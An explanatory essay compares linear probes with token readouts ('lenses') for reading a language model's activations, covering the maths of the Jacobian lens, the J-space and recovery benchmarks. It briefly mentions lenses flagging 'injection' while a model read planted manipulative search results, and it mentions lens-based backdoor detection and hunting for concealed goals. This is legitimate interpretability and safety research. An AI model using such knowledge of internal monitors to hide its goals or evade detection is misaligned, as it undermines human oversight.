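# Probes and token readouts: can reading a language model's internal state in words replace mapping its concept directions?

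## Concept directions, token readouts and the question between them

A language model predicts the next piece of a text by passing long lists of numbers through dozens of layers of arithmetic. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for, mainly in two ways. A *probe* is a small classifier that tests the numbers for a single concept, which a researcher has chosen in advance and illustrated with labelled examples. A *token readout*, or *lens*, turns the same numbers into a ranked list of words without requiring anyone to choose a concept first.

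A short prompt shows the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's model, completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it is hard to see how a model would get from webs to eight without some internal representation of a spider.

A researcher who suspected this could build a spider probe. She would run the prompt, take the numbers from a middle layer and get a single score for how closely they resemble the numbers produced by other texts that imply a spider. She would learn nothing about legs or webs from that score, and if she had built an ant probe instead, she would have learned only that there was probably no ant. A token readout doesn't require her to choose a concept in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) applied a token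 readout called the Jacobian lens to this prompt, and "spider" appeared in the word list at intermediate layers.

The list depends on the layer and the lens. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tests a similar prompt ("FACT: the animal that spins webs has") on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and the spider concept tops the list from layer 22 to layer 24, after which the list shifts towards "legs" and "claws". The logit lens, an older and simpler readout, gives filler such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers charted. With this lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

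In an example like this, the lens looks like much the better choice, because it gives the concept in plain English and needs no training examples. The replacement question is whether, in general, reading a model's state in words can replace mapping its concepts one direction at a time.

### The numbers themselves

A model receives text as *tokens*, strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. Many common words are single tokens, and rarer ones are split into several. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness".

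The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes something like the token's possible meanings. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from earlier in the text (so that "bat" after "baseball" may lose its animal meaning), and a feed-forward block processes the vector at its own position. Neither block overwrites what it receives. Each adds its result to a running total:

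$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \text{update}_\ell$$

Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*, because every layer reads from it and adds to it. Its value at one layer $\ell$ and one position in the text is an *activation*, written $h_\ell$. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, an activation is a list of 1,600 numbers. In more recent models, the list usually has several thousand.

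After the last layer, the model converts this list into a score for each token in its vocabulary. It uses the *unembedding matrix*, $W_U$, which has one row per token (50,257 rows in GPT-2). To score a token, the model rescales the final activation and takes its inner product with that token's row, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the products. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. These steps translate the final activation into token probabilities exactly, but nothing guarantees that they work on activations from the middle layers, and most of the technical work on lenses is about that problem.

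### Finding a direction and acting on it

A single entry in an activation rarely represents anything a person would name, because a concept is usually spread over many entries and each entry contributes to many concepts. In many experiments, researchers have found that a concept corresponds roughly to a *direction*, a vector $v$ whose inner product with the activation, $v \cdot h$, is large when the concept is active. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can have far more of these directions than the activation has entries, provided that only a few are active at once.

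To fit a linear probe, a researcher collects activations from texts with the concept and texts without it. One method is logistic regression, which adjusts a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ until $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, a number between 0 and 1, matches the labels as closely as possible; $w$ is then the concept direction. Another method, difference of means, takes less computation. It subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. Gurnee and colleagues use a version of this second method for unspoken intermediates like the spider. They average over prompts that imply the same intermediate through different cues and ask different questions about it, then subtract the average over all the intermediates. If every spider prompt asked about legs, the "spider" direction would probably also partly represent legs.

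Directions can also be learned without labels, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that learns to reconstruct each activation from a few features out of a very large set. Each SAE *feature* is a direction whose meaning someone has to work out afterwards, usually from the texts that activate it most.

Once a researcher has a direction, she can use it to change the model's activations as it runs. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, and *ablation* removes the activation's component along it. A *swap* exchanges the activation's coordinates along two concepts' directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Swapping the "spider" and "ant" coordinates while Claude processes the prompt above changes its answer from 8 to 6.

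### Ten years of probes and lenses

Probes came first, from work on image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate softmax classifier to the activations of each layer while keeping the network fixed. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many points at once without changing it. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error rate fell almost continuously from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

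Alain and Bengio explain that result by noting that a probe measures how much of the information in a layer a linear classifier can use, rather than how much the layer holds. The usable amount can grow from one layer to the next, even though no layer can hold more information about the image than the layer before it. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same photograph as raw hexadecimal code. The code contains the same information, but a person could not decode it in time to run away.

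Researchers applied the method to language models with little change. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding software vulnerabilities, describes the usual setup, in which researchers place one probe after each layer and train it to predict a characteristic they defined beforehand, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

Lenses began in 2020, when the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's final dictionary to activations from its intermediate layers. The middle layers often gave reasonable early guesses at the next token, and later layers refined them, though the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. This *logit lens* works because layers only add to the residual stream, so a direction tends to keep roughly the same meaning from one layer to the next. Where the meaning drifts, the readout degrades. The *tuned lens* addressed the drift by training a correction for each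 layer so that the readout matched the model's eventual output. That target makes it less suited to finding an unspoken intermediate like the spider, because on such prompts, Gurnee and colleagues found, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer.

The *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, uses a correction based on the effect that a small change in an activation has on the model's final state at that position and at later ones. This effect is averaged over a thousand prompts, so the correction does not depend on the model's answer to any one of them. The words at the top of the list are those that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later.

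Nostalgebraist had used a lens to watch a prediction take shape. Gurnee and colleagues later argued that the directions behind the words are a small, privileged set that the model reasons with. They also split probe directions into the part that a few token directions can rebuild and the remainder. This work, as much as the lens itself, gave the replacement question its present form, because researchers could now measure how much of a concept direction the words capture.

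Outside reactions were favourable, with reservations. Anthropic had invited commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Another commentator, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the method finds something significant inside models, but adds that it is easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis of such results.

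### Encoded, used, reportable

Much of the disagreement about probes and lenses comes from running three claims together. Each is a sense in which an account of an activation could be faithful:

- Information is *encoded* if someone can decode it from the activation.
- It is *used* if it affects what the model does.
- It is *reportable* if the model can put it into words.

A probe by itself establishes only encoding, which is the weakest of these. Alain and Bengio ask, "Is there any information about factor ____ present in this part of the model?" The answer can be yes even when the network doesn't use that information. In their experiments on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the first layers, although the weights were random and the network was not using the digit's identity for anything. The gap between encoding and use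 persists in trained language models. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that a probe on the model Minerva-7B could tell true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77, but failed to engage the mechanism behind the model's false answers.

A model can also use information that appears in a token readout only when the model has to report it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages with line breaks at a regular width. When the task was to continue such a passage, Claude broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some running count of characters, yet in their example no number appeared anywhere in the Jacobian lens's readout. When the task was to state the line length, Claude answered "46", and number tokens appeared at twenty positions.

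The reverse also occurred, where a word appeared in the readout but the model didn't use its direction. On a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout both when the model had to name the language and when it only had to continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name the language as French, but its continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. The model was clearly using the fact that the text was Spanish to continue it, but not through the direction for the word "Spanish".

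The line-length result also bears on what "reportable" should mean. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes the lens as a way to find what a model does not output but could if asked. That description seems slightly too broad, because the model could state the count if asked, but the lens missed it until somebody asked. The lens picks up something closer to information that is already in a form suited to words.

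Whether token readouts can replace probes is therefore three questions, one for each kind of information. For encoded information, the question is whether every concept that a good probe can decode also appears recognisably in the word list. For information in use, it is whether token directions identify the part of the activation that later layers use, and do so at least as well as a probe's direction. For reportable information, it is whether the list matches what the model would answer. Probes hardly compete here, since a high probe score is no evidence that the model can name the concept. A token readout could do very well on reportable information and badly on encoded information, and that difference matters a good deal to someone looking for a concealed goal.

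### What speaks for replacement, and what against

The obvious drawback of probing is that someone has to write or collect labeled examples, and any accidental regularity in them ends up in the direction. A larger problem is that people can't fit a probe for a concept they haven't thought of. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language account of the Jacobian lens work, lists some words that came up unprompted: "ERROR" while Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, and "injection" and "fake" while it read search results planted to manipulate it. When the input was the raw letters of a protein sequence, the protein's biological function appeared. A team relying on probes would have had to anticipate each of these concepts and build a probe for it. The lens needs one matrix per layer, computed once for the whole model. Its output is a list of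 words that a person can read without first working out what each direction means, as they would have to with an SAE.

However, a vocabulary does not list everything a model represents. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) points out that a concept's name may span several tokens, and that its representation may hold more than the name. "Prompt injection", for example, comes out of the Jacobian lens as two separate entries, which the reader has to put together. Other content has no everyday name. Gurnee and colleagues found that SAE features outside the reach of the token directions are mostly syntactic and bookkeeping features, and that the couple of dozen token directions active at a typical moment account for at most a tenth of the variance in an activation. Variance does not measure importance, so this figure alone does not show how much the model uses those directions. The readout is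 mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and they could not tell whether the model has nothing verbal there or the lens fails to read it.

Even a good list of tokens leaves out how the concepts are related. A readout can include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing that a spider has eight legs. *Text readouts*, in which a language model describes an activation in whole sentences, can express such relations, but they take more compute and add the risk of *confabulation*, a fluent description with no basis in the activation. Token and text readouts together can be called *verbal access*.

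Lenses are attractive because their output is easy to read, but that readability can also mislead. *J-Space* observes that a list containing "spider" looks convincing because the reader already knows the intended answer. Labels for a probe take a lot of work to collect, but the researcher can hold some of them back and count the probe's mistakes on them. To measure a lens's error rate, someone must likewise apply it to cases where the right answer is known.

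## Why a token readout is a set of ready-made probes

Probes and lenses use almost the same arithmetic. Each token's place in a lens's list depends on an inner product between the activation and a fixed direction, just as a probe's score does. Most of the differences between them follow from where the directions come from.

### One formula for three lenses

All three lenses reuse the model's own final steps (normalisation, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and softmax) on an activation $h$ from a middle layer. They differ in the matrix $A$ that they apply first:

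$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A h)\big)$$

$A$ stands in for all the layers that $h$ has yet to pass through.

The logit lens sets $A$ to the identity matrix, leaving $h$ unchanged. It therefore relies on a concept's direction at layer 20, say, already matching its direction at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, cites earlier findings that the statistics of two layers differ more when more layers separate them. The logit lens is also biased towards certain tokens and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

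The tuned lens trains a separate $A$ for each layer, along with a constant vector $b$ that it adds to $Ah$. It is trained to match the model's own output, which takes the place of the labels used to train a probe. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in about the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the trained matrix is effectively the identity, and the tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens only because of $b$. Since $b$ is the same for every text, this improvement doesn't come from information in the activation.

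The Jacobian lens sets $A$ to an average of derivatives:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{t \to t'}\big], \qquad \text{where } D_{t \to t'} = \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}$$

Each $D_{t \to t'}$ is a *Jacobian*, a square table of derivatives. The number in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which entry $i$ of the final activation at position $t'$ changes as entry $j$ of the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes. Position $t'$ is either $t$ or later, because a language model passes information only forwards through the text. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over pairs of positions and over prompts.

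An invented model whose activations have only two entries shows what the correction does. Its vocabulary has two tokens, with rows (1, 0) for "the" and (0, 1) for "spider" in $W_U$. Its later layers swap the two coordinates, so

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the middle-layer activation is $h = (1, 0)$. The logit lens computes the inner products with $h$ itself, which gives 1 for "the" and 0 for "spider". The Jacobian lens first computes $Jh = (0, 1)$, which gives 0 for "the" and 1 for "spider". Normalisation multiplies both scores by the same number here, so it can't change the order. The activation was going to become "spider", but the logit lens ranks "the" first because it applies the last layer's dictionary to a layer that uses different coordinates.

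### Why the derivative has to be an average

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) froze the nonlinear parts of several open models at the values they took on a given input. The resulting Jacobian matrices reproduced the model's output on that input to within about one part in a million. But every new text needed a new set of matrices, so they can't supply a fixed direction for "spider".

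A Jacobian taken from a single prompt also mixes a concept's general tendency to be put into words with how the concept is used in that prompt, and Gurnee and colleagues wanted to separate the two. In the prompt about the legs of the animal that spins webs, a stronger spider representation makes "8" more likely, so the Jacobian would translate "spider" partly as "8". In a text about fear of spiders, the same representation would favour other words. Over many texts, these particular uses should mostly cancel, leaving the effect they share, which is to make the word "spider" itself more likely.

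The two-entry model can show the cancelling. Suppose that two prompts give these Jacobians:

$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

For $h = (1, 0)$, the first gives (2, 1) and puts "the" on top, while the second gives (−2, 1) and puts "spider" on top. Their average is the swap of coordinates from before. But the side effects cancel only because the two uses differ. If a concept had the same side effect in most of the texts, the average would keep it.

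To compute $J$, Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, sampled from text like that used in pretraining. For each sequence the procedure is:

1. Run the model forwards and store the activations at every layer and position.
2. Pick one entry of the final activation and run a backward pass from that entry at all positions at once. For each earlier activation, this gives its total effect on that entry, at its own position and all later ones.
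3. Average the result over positions. This is one row of the matrix.
4. Repeat for every entry, so that an activation with 4,000 entries takes 4,000 backward passes (in practice, software runs many of them together).

Averaging the matrices from all the sequences gives $J$, with one matrix per layer. On Sonnet 4.5, the default lens stops at the second-to-last layer because including the final block sometimes added noise to the readouts.

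Step 2 sums the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. *REVEAL* (2026) also points this out about the published code. The difference should not matter in practice if every pair of positions counts equally, because the sum is then always 64.5 times the average in a sequence of 128 tokens, and normalisation removes a constant factor. More important for what the readout means, *REVEAL* also notes that the derivatives are computed on a fixed text. They include the effects that a change at one position has on later positions through attention, but not the chance that the model would have written different words in between.

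The average has drawbacks too. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* objects that it pools positions where the model is doing very different things, some of them with noisy Jacobians. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total. These pairs either linked a position to itself or a close neighbour, or involved one of a few special positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. So although the definition covers everything the model might say later in the text, in practice the average gives most weight to what comes next and to a few influential positions. Yan and colleagues improved the lens by keeping only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians, which suggests that the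 full average contains a fair amount of noise.

$J$ is a derivative, so it describes the effect of a *small* change in the activation, but the lens multiplies $J$ by the whole activation, which is not small. In Golden's comparison, the ordinary Jacobian, without the frozen parts, did not reproduce the model's output even on the text it was computed from. $Jh$ is therefore closer to a sum of effects, each measured for a small change and then scaled up, than to a forecast of the final activation.

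### Every token has its own direction

The formula for the lens looks more complicated than a probe because it involves two matrices and a normalisation. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, show how little of that affects the ranking. Many recent models normalise a vector $z$ by computing $\Gamma z / r(z)$. Here $r(z)$ is the typical size of the entries of $z$, and $\Gamma$ is a fixed diagonal matrix of gains that the model learned in training. If $u_c$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $c$, the token's score before softmax is

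$$\frac{u_c \cdot \Gamma J h}{r(Jh)} = \frac{v_c \cdot h}{r(Jh)}, \qquad \text{where } v_c = J^\top \Gamma^\top u_c$$

The denominator is positive and the same for every token, and softmax preserves order. The ranking therefore depends only on $v_c \cdot h$, the inner product of the activation with the *token direction* $v_c$, which is fixed for each layer. With the gains absorbed into $W_U$, the token directions are the rows of $W_U J$. In the two-entry example, the direction for "spider" at the middle layer is (1, 0), although its row in the final dictionary is (0, 1).

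A logistic-regression probe computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, which ranks activations by $w \cdot h$. A Jacobian lens for a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary is therefore 100,000 linear probes that share one matrix and need no labelled examples. The same holds for the logit lens, with $J$ replaced by the identity, and for the tuned lens, except that its constant vector gives each token something like a probe's $b$.

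Gurnee and colleagues sometimes use token directions this way, ignoring the rest of the list and checking whether one token's score exceeds a threshold. However, a token direction doesn't come with a threshold, whereas a trained probe gets one from its labels. Comparisons between texts are also less clear-cut than comparisons within a list, because $r(Jh)$ changes with each activation. A token's raw inner product may be higher in one text while its rank is higher in another, and the formula doesn't determine which one measures how strongly the concept is present.

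Token directions can also be combined into a probe for something broader than a word. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) used them to find where a model becomes uncertain as it reasons. They sorted words for doubt into four categories (ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty) and matched each category with words for certainty. For each category, they took the difference between the average token direction of the doubt words and that of the certainty words. This is the difference-of-means method with words in place of texts. They report that an uncertainty score built this way beat established methods on three reasoning models and four benchmarks, without using any data on which answers were right. The score is also multiplied by the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, so the result can't be attributed to the directions alone.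 The method requires no labeled texts, but someone still has to decide to look for uncertainty and choose words for it.

Directions are harder to build for concepts with longer names. Gong and colleagues point out that adding or averaging the directions for "black" and "hole" gives the same vector for "black hole" as for "hole black", so a direction for the whole phrase has to be found another way.

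### Why linear readouts work at all

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) offers an architectural explanation for why inner products can reveal much about a network despite its many nonlinear steps. Some parts of a transformer receive information from the residual stream through a purely linear map, including the unembedding matrix and the part of each attention head that determines what it copies from one position to another. To detect a feature such as "France", such a part computes some $w \cdot h$. If two texts must give the same result, their internal states $h$ can differ only in directions at right angles to $w$. The component that matters therefore has to lie along $w$ in every text, whether the text mentions Paris or Marseille.

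They tested this by training a small two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with a nonlinear network in place of the usual linear unembedding. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some training runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, a known linear solution to this kind of problem, and the probe succeeded. A nonlinear output evidently allows the model to use a linear format without requiring it.

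Saurez and colleagues argue that a token supplies the direction for its own concept. They feed a word such as "France" into the model and take the resulting activation, whereas a lens works back from the output dictionary. In LLaMA3-8B, they compared these activations with those for texts that only imply the class. Class words were closer to their own class than to the others in most attention heads, from 86.0% of heads for cartoon characters to 97.6% for animals.

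The theorem is narrower than the title suggests. It covers only features that some part of the model reads linearly, so it comes close to assuming what it is meant to explain. The feed-forward blocks and the choice of where to attend are nonlinear, and the theorem doesn't restrict the format of information that only they use. Under the theory, the word's activation should be proportional to the concept direction, but the attention-head test shows only that it is closer to the right direction than to the wrong ones. That is enough to sort texts into known classes, but a lot of the concept could still lie elsewhere. Still, the argument gives a reason to expect token directions to work for concepts that the model is preparing to output as words, because the unembedding will have to read those linearly.

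### The template lens, a probe with a lens's label

The clearest link between the two families is a method that belongs to both. Gurnee and colleagues built the *template lens* because the Jacobian lens has no direction for words like "photosynthesis" that span several tokens. They drew up a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, they asked Claude to write short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it, without using it anywhere. They ran the model on the passages and averaged the activations at the final position, giving a mean $m_c$ for word $c$. The direction is then

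$$d_c = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(m_c - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable.

The term $m_c - \mu$ is a difference of means. Multiplying it by the inverse covariance reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot anyway, and turns it into a *linear discriminant*, a standard classifier from statistics. The template lens is therefore a trained linear probe. The only difference is that its label describes what the model is about to output, while a probe's label usually describes the text.

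How does a classifier fitted to examples relate to an average of derivatives? *Stein's lemma*, a result about normal distributions, says that under certain conditions they are the same thing. If $x$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $g$ is a smooth function of $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)(x - \mu)\big]$$

In one dimension, the proof is a single integration by parts, which moves the derivative from $g$ to the bell curve. The slope of the bell curve at $x$ is its height times $-(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$, and that factor appears on the right-hand side.

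Let $x$ be the activation and $g(x)$ the probability that the model says word $c$ next. The left-hand side is the average gradient of that probability, which is close to what the Jacobian lens computes. On the right-hand side, $g(x)$ weights each activation by the same probability, so the weighted average of $x - \mu$ is the word's overall probability times $m_c - \mu$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the template direction, apart from a constant factor and the small $\lambda$.

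Yan and colleagues apply the same lemma to the whole matrix. They consider the function $f$ that takes an activation to the average of the final activations at its own position and later ones. If activations were normally distributed, the average Jacobian of $f$ would equal

$$\text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

which is the matrix that a least-squares regression would find if someone trained it to predict those final activations from $h$. The Jacobian lens would then be the best linear predictor of where the model is heading, obtained without running a regression.

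Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma's conditions don't hold exactly. Activations are not normally distributed, and the probability of the next word depends on the rest of the text as well as on one activation. The Jacobian lens also differentiates the final activation rather than the probability. An extreme example shows how much the shape of the distribution can matter. Suppose an activation has a single entry that is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, and let $g(x) = x^3$. A regression on this data finds a slope of 1, because the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on the line $y = x$. The derivative is $3x^2$, which is 3 at both points. The results differ because the derivative measures the effect of moving the activation slightly away from these two values, which are the only ones the regression uses.

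Yan and colleagues derive two sources of error for the real lens. Activations depart from a normal distribution, and the model has curvature that no single matrix can reproduce. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output. This gives one reason why the lens's readouts are so noisy in early layers, but it doesn't show that those layers hold any verbal content that the lens misses.

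Correlational and gradient directions also behave differently. Gurnee and colleagues found that the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes skips ahead to the answer. A correlational direction for "8" picks up anything that tends to come before an "8", including signs that the question is about legs. A gradient leaves out whatever accompanies the word without making it more likely, which helps someone looking for the steps on the way to an answer. But a gradient can miss a representation whose effect appears only when it is strong, or whose effects point in opposite directions in different texts.

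Lenses and probes therefore differ in two independent ways: in what the direction is supposed to detect, and in how someone estimates it.

| Method | What the direction detects | How the direction is estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | A property of the text | Correlation with a researcher's labels |
| Template lens | A listed word that the model is about to say | Correlation, using passages that lead up to the word |
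| Tuned lens | The model's next token | Correlation with the model's own output |
| Logit lens | The model's next token | No estimate; reuses the final layer's directions |
| Jacobian lens | A token the model may say now or later | Average gradient |

A probe and the Jacobian lens use different kinds of estimate and different kinds of label, so either difference could explain why they disagree about an activation. Comparing both with the template lens would help show which difference is responsible, because the template lens uses the probe's kind of estimate and the Jacobian lens's kind of label.

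### The J-space and its size

Each token direction detects one word. To measure how much of an activation the words capture together, Gurnee and colleagues needed to define a region of activation space that belongs to the tokens. Including every combination of token directions would be useless, because every activation would then count as fully verbal. The vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has entries, so the directions are *overcomplete*, meaning that they typically span the whole space and that any given activation can be written as a combination of them in many ways.

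They therefore limited the number of directions. The *J-space* at a layer is the set of points that a short sum of token directions can reach:

$$a_1 v_{c_1} + a_2 v_{c_2} + \dots + a_k v_{c_k}, \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

with $k$ usually no more than 25. The weights can't be negative, so a sum can contain some "spider" but can't subtract any. In two dimensions with $k = 1$, the J-space would be a bundle of rays from the origin, one per token, with empty space between them. With larger $k$ the rays become cones, but they still fill only a small part of the space. The *J-space component* of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and the *remainder* is the difference between the two.

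Gurnee and colleagues find the component with an algorithm called gradient pursuit, which adds token directions step by step according to how well they match the part of the activation that is still unexplained. The selected tokens differ from those at the top of the lens's list. The tokens "spider", "spiders" and "Spider" probably have similar directions, so all three would score highly on the lens when only one concept is present. Once the sum contains one of them, adding the others would explain little more of the activation.

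The same procedure works on a concept direction, so it can describe a probe in words. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) does this both by rebuilding the direction from a few token directions and by listing the tokens whose directions have the highest and lowest inner products with it.

Gurnee and colleagues measured the limit of 25 by adding token directions one at a time and stopping when the next one improved the reconstruction less than the same step did with random directions. They compared against random directions because, with so many directions to choose from, a few will fit anything slightly by chance. The median number of useful directions was close to zero in the first third of the layers, then levelled off at about 25 in the middle layers. The ceiling of 10% of activation variance, mentioned earlier, counts only what these directions explain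 beyond what random directions do. SAE features gave a similar result: among those that don't simply trigger the next word, at most about 15% had directions that pointed clearly at a few tokens.

The lens's top 25 directions may represent fewer than 25 ideas. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read ranked in the lens's top 25 at any comma, even when a word counted if it ranked there in any middle layer. In a single layer, only one or two did. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 of the category's words appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not reached yet. The model seems to have represented the category, which the lens showed as many of its members.

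These figures depend on choices that have little to do with the model's computation. Gurnee and colleagues call the value of $k$ somewhat arbitrary. A larger $k$ moves content from the remainder into the J-space component, and a larger vocabulary, such as one with directions for whole phrases, would do the same. A concept direction that falls mostly into the remainder may therefore represent something with no name, or something whose name is longer than one token.

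### Two directions for the past tense

In another invented example, a probe and a token direction for the same concept are both sound but give different results. Activations again have two entries. A researcher fits a past-tense probe to ordinary sentences and gets $w = (6, 0.5)$. The token "past" has the direction $v = (0, 1)$. She tries both on two activations, one from a past-tense passage and one from a present-tense passage that the model was told to imagine in the past.

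| Activation | Probe score, $w \cdot h$ | Token score, $v \cdot h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Real past-tense text, $h = (6, 0.5)$ | 36.25 | 0.5 |
| Imagined past, $h = (0, 3)$ | 1.5 | 3 |

The probe scores the real past tense about 24 times as high as the imagined one, while the token direction scores the imagined past six times as high as the real one. Neither is faulty, because they measure different things. The probe measures what its labels record, which is whether the text is in the past tense, and the token direction measures whether the activation favours the word "past". Later experiments show that probes and token directions also disagree in this way in real models.

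If "past" is the only token direction, the J-space component of the probe direction is (0, 0.5) and the remainder is (6, 0). The component accounts for less than 1% of the direction's squared length, yet a researcher who labeled the probe with its highest-scoring token would still get "past", the right word. A correct label is therefore weak evidence that the token direction could replace the probe direction.

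The example doesn't show which of the two coordinates the model uses. Later layers might use the first to choose verb endings and the second only when someone asks about the tense. Or the probe for the first might have detected information that later layers ignore. The inner products and the 1% would be the same in both cases. The gradient behind the Jacobian lens helps somewhat because it measures an effect on the output, but it measures the effect of a small change in the activation, averaged over a thousand other texts. Learning what the model uses on a particular prompt requires changing the activation on that prompt and seeing whether the answer changes.

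The formulas also don't show how often a lens is right. They guarantee that each token has a direction, but "spider" may still rank low on the list when the model is representing a spider.

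## How often each method finds a known concept

For probes, tests with known answers come from the labelled data. For lenses, someone had to write them.

### Six sets of prompts with an unspoken step

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They call the sets multihop, multilingual, order-of-operations, poetry, association and typo. A multihop prompt might require the model to think of Mars before answering "red". Each hidden concept is a single token, and for each prompt they chose one position in the text to look for it.

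A lens *recovers* the intermediate at $k$ if the word is among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, and *pass@k* is the fraction of intermediates it recovers. Each lens's overall score is the area under the curve of pass@k against $\log k$, scaled so that a lens that always ranked the intermediate first would score 1. Because the scale is logarithmic, moving a word from rank 100 to rank 10 raises the score as much as moving it from rank 10 to rank 1.

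The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets, even when it was averaged over as few as 10 texts instead of 1,000. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multihop and association and large on the other four. The tuned lens scored below both, and on association and poetry it recovered almost nothing. In those two sets, the reading position is a full stop or a line break, where a prediction of the next token gives little information about the concept the model is representing.

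For the Mars prompt, the Jacobian lens's top word is first "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gives "Mars" and "red" in the same upper layers, but below about 58% of the model's depth it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks in some layers.

The tuned lens earned its reputation on a different test, predicting the model's own output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) presented it as more predictive and reliable than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues ran that test too. The tuned lens did best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens came last, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. The ranking of the lenses therefore depends on which word the tester counts as correct.

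*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on two small models from 2019. The logit lens won at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where it lost the remaining layer by one rank (221 against 220). More data and tuning didn't change the outcome. At ranks like these, someone reading the first ten entries wouldn't see the word with either lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a far larger model. The Jacobian lens's correction may only help in models with enough layers for the coordinates to drift, but two replication attempts are too few to establish that.

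Some misses occur because the Jacobian lens fails to show a concept that is present. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-Lens making J-Lens more faithful on early layers*, changed the backward pass that computes the Jacobian so that errors build up less as it moves back through the layers. They report clearer readouts in early layers, including some relevant concepts that the Jacobian lens misses.

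*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a further variant, the J++-lens, which is partly a probe because it is fitted using labelled tasks. The fitting procedure weights several groups of Jacobians so that the lens reads out the known intermediate on these tasks. For example, one task asks for the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, and the lens should give "heart". The labels are unrelated to what a user later looks for (backdoors, in that paper), so the lens still works on concepts that nobody labelled. But a high score on unspoken intermediates would mean less for this lens, because it was trained on that kind of question.

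### How many hits are luck?

Counting a hit at any layer gives a lens many chances. Gurnee and colleagues report results on 25 layers, so a word has 250 places in which to make a top ten. If each list were a random shuffle of 100,000 tokens, a given word would still get into at least one top ten only about 0.25% of the time. For the top 1,000 the figure would be about 22%, so hits at large $k$ are much weaker evidence. (Neighbouring layers give similar lists, which makes the real number of independent chances smaller.)

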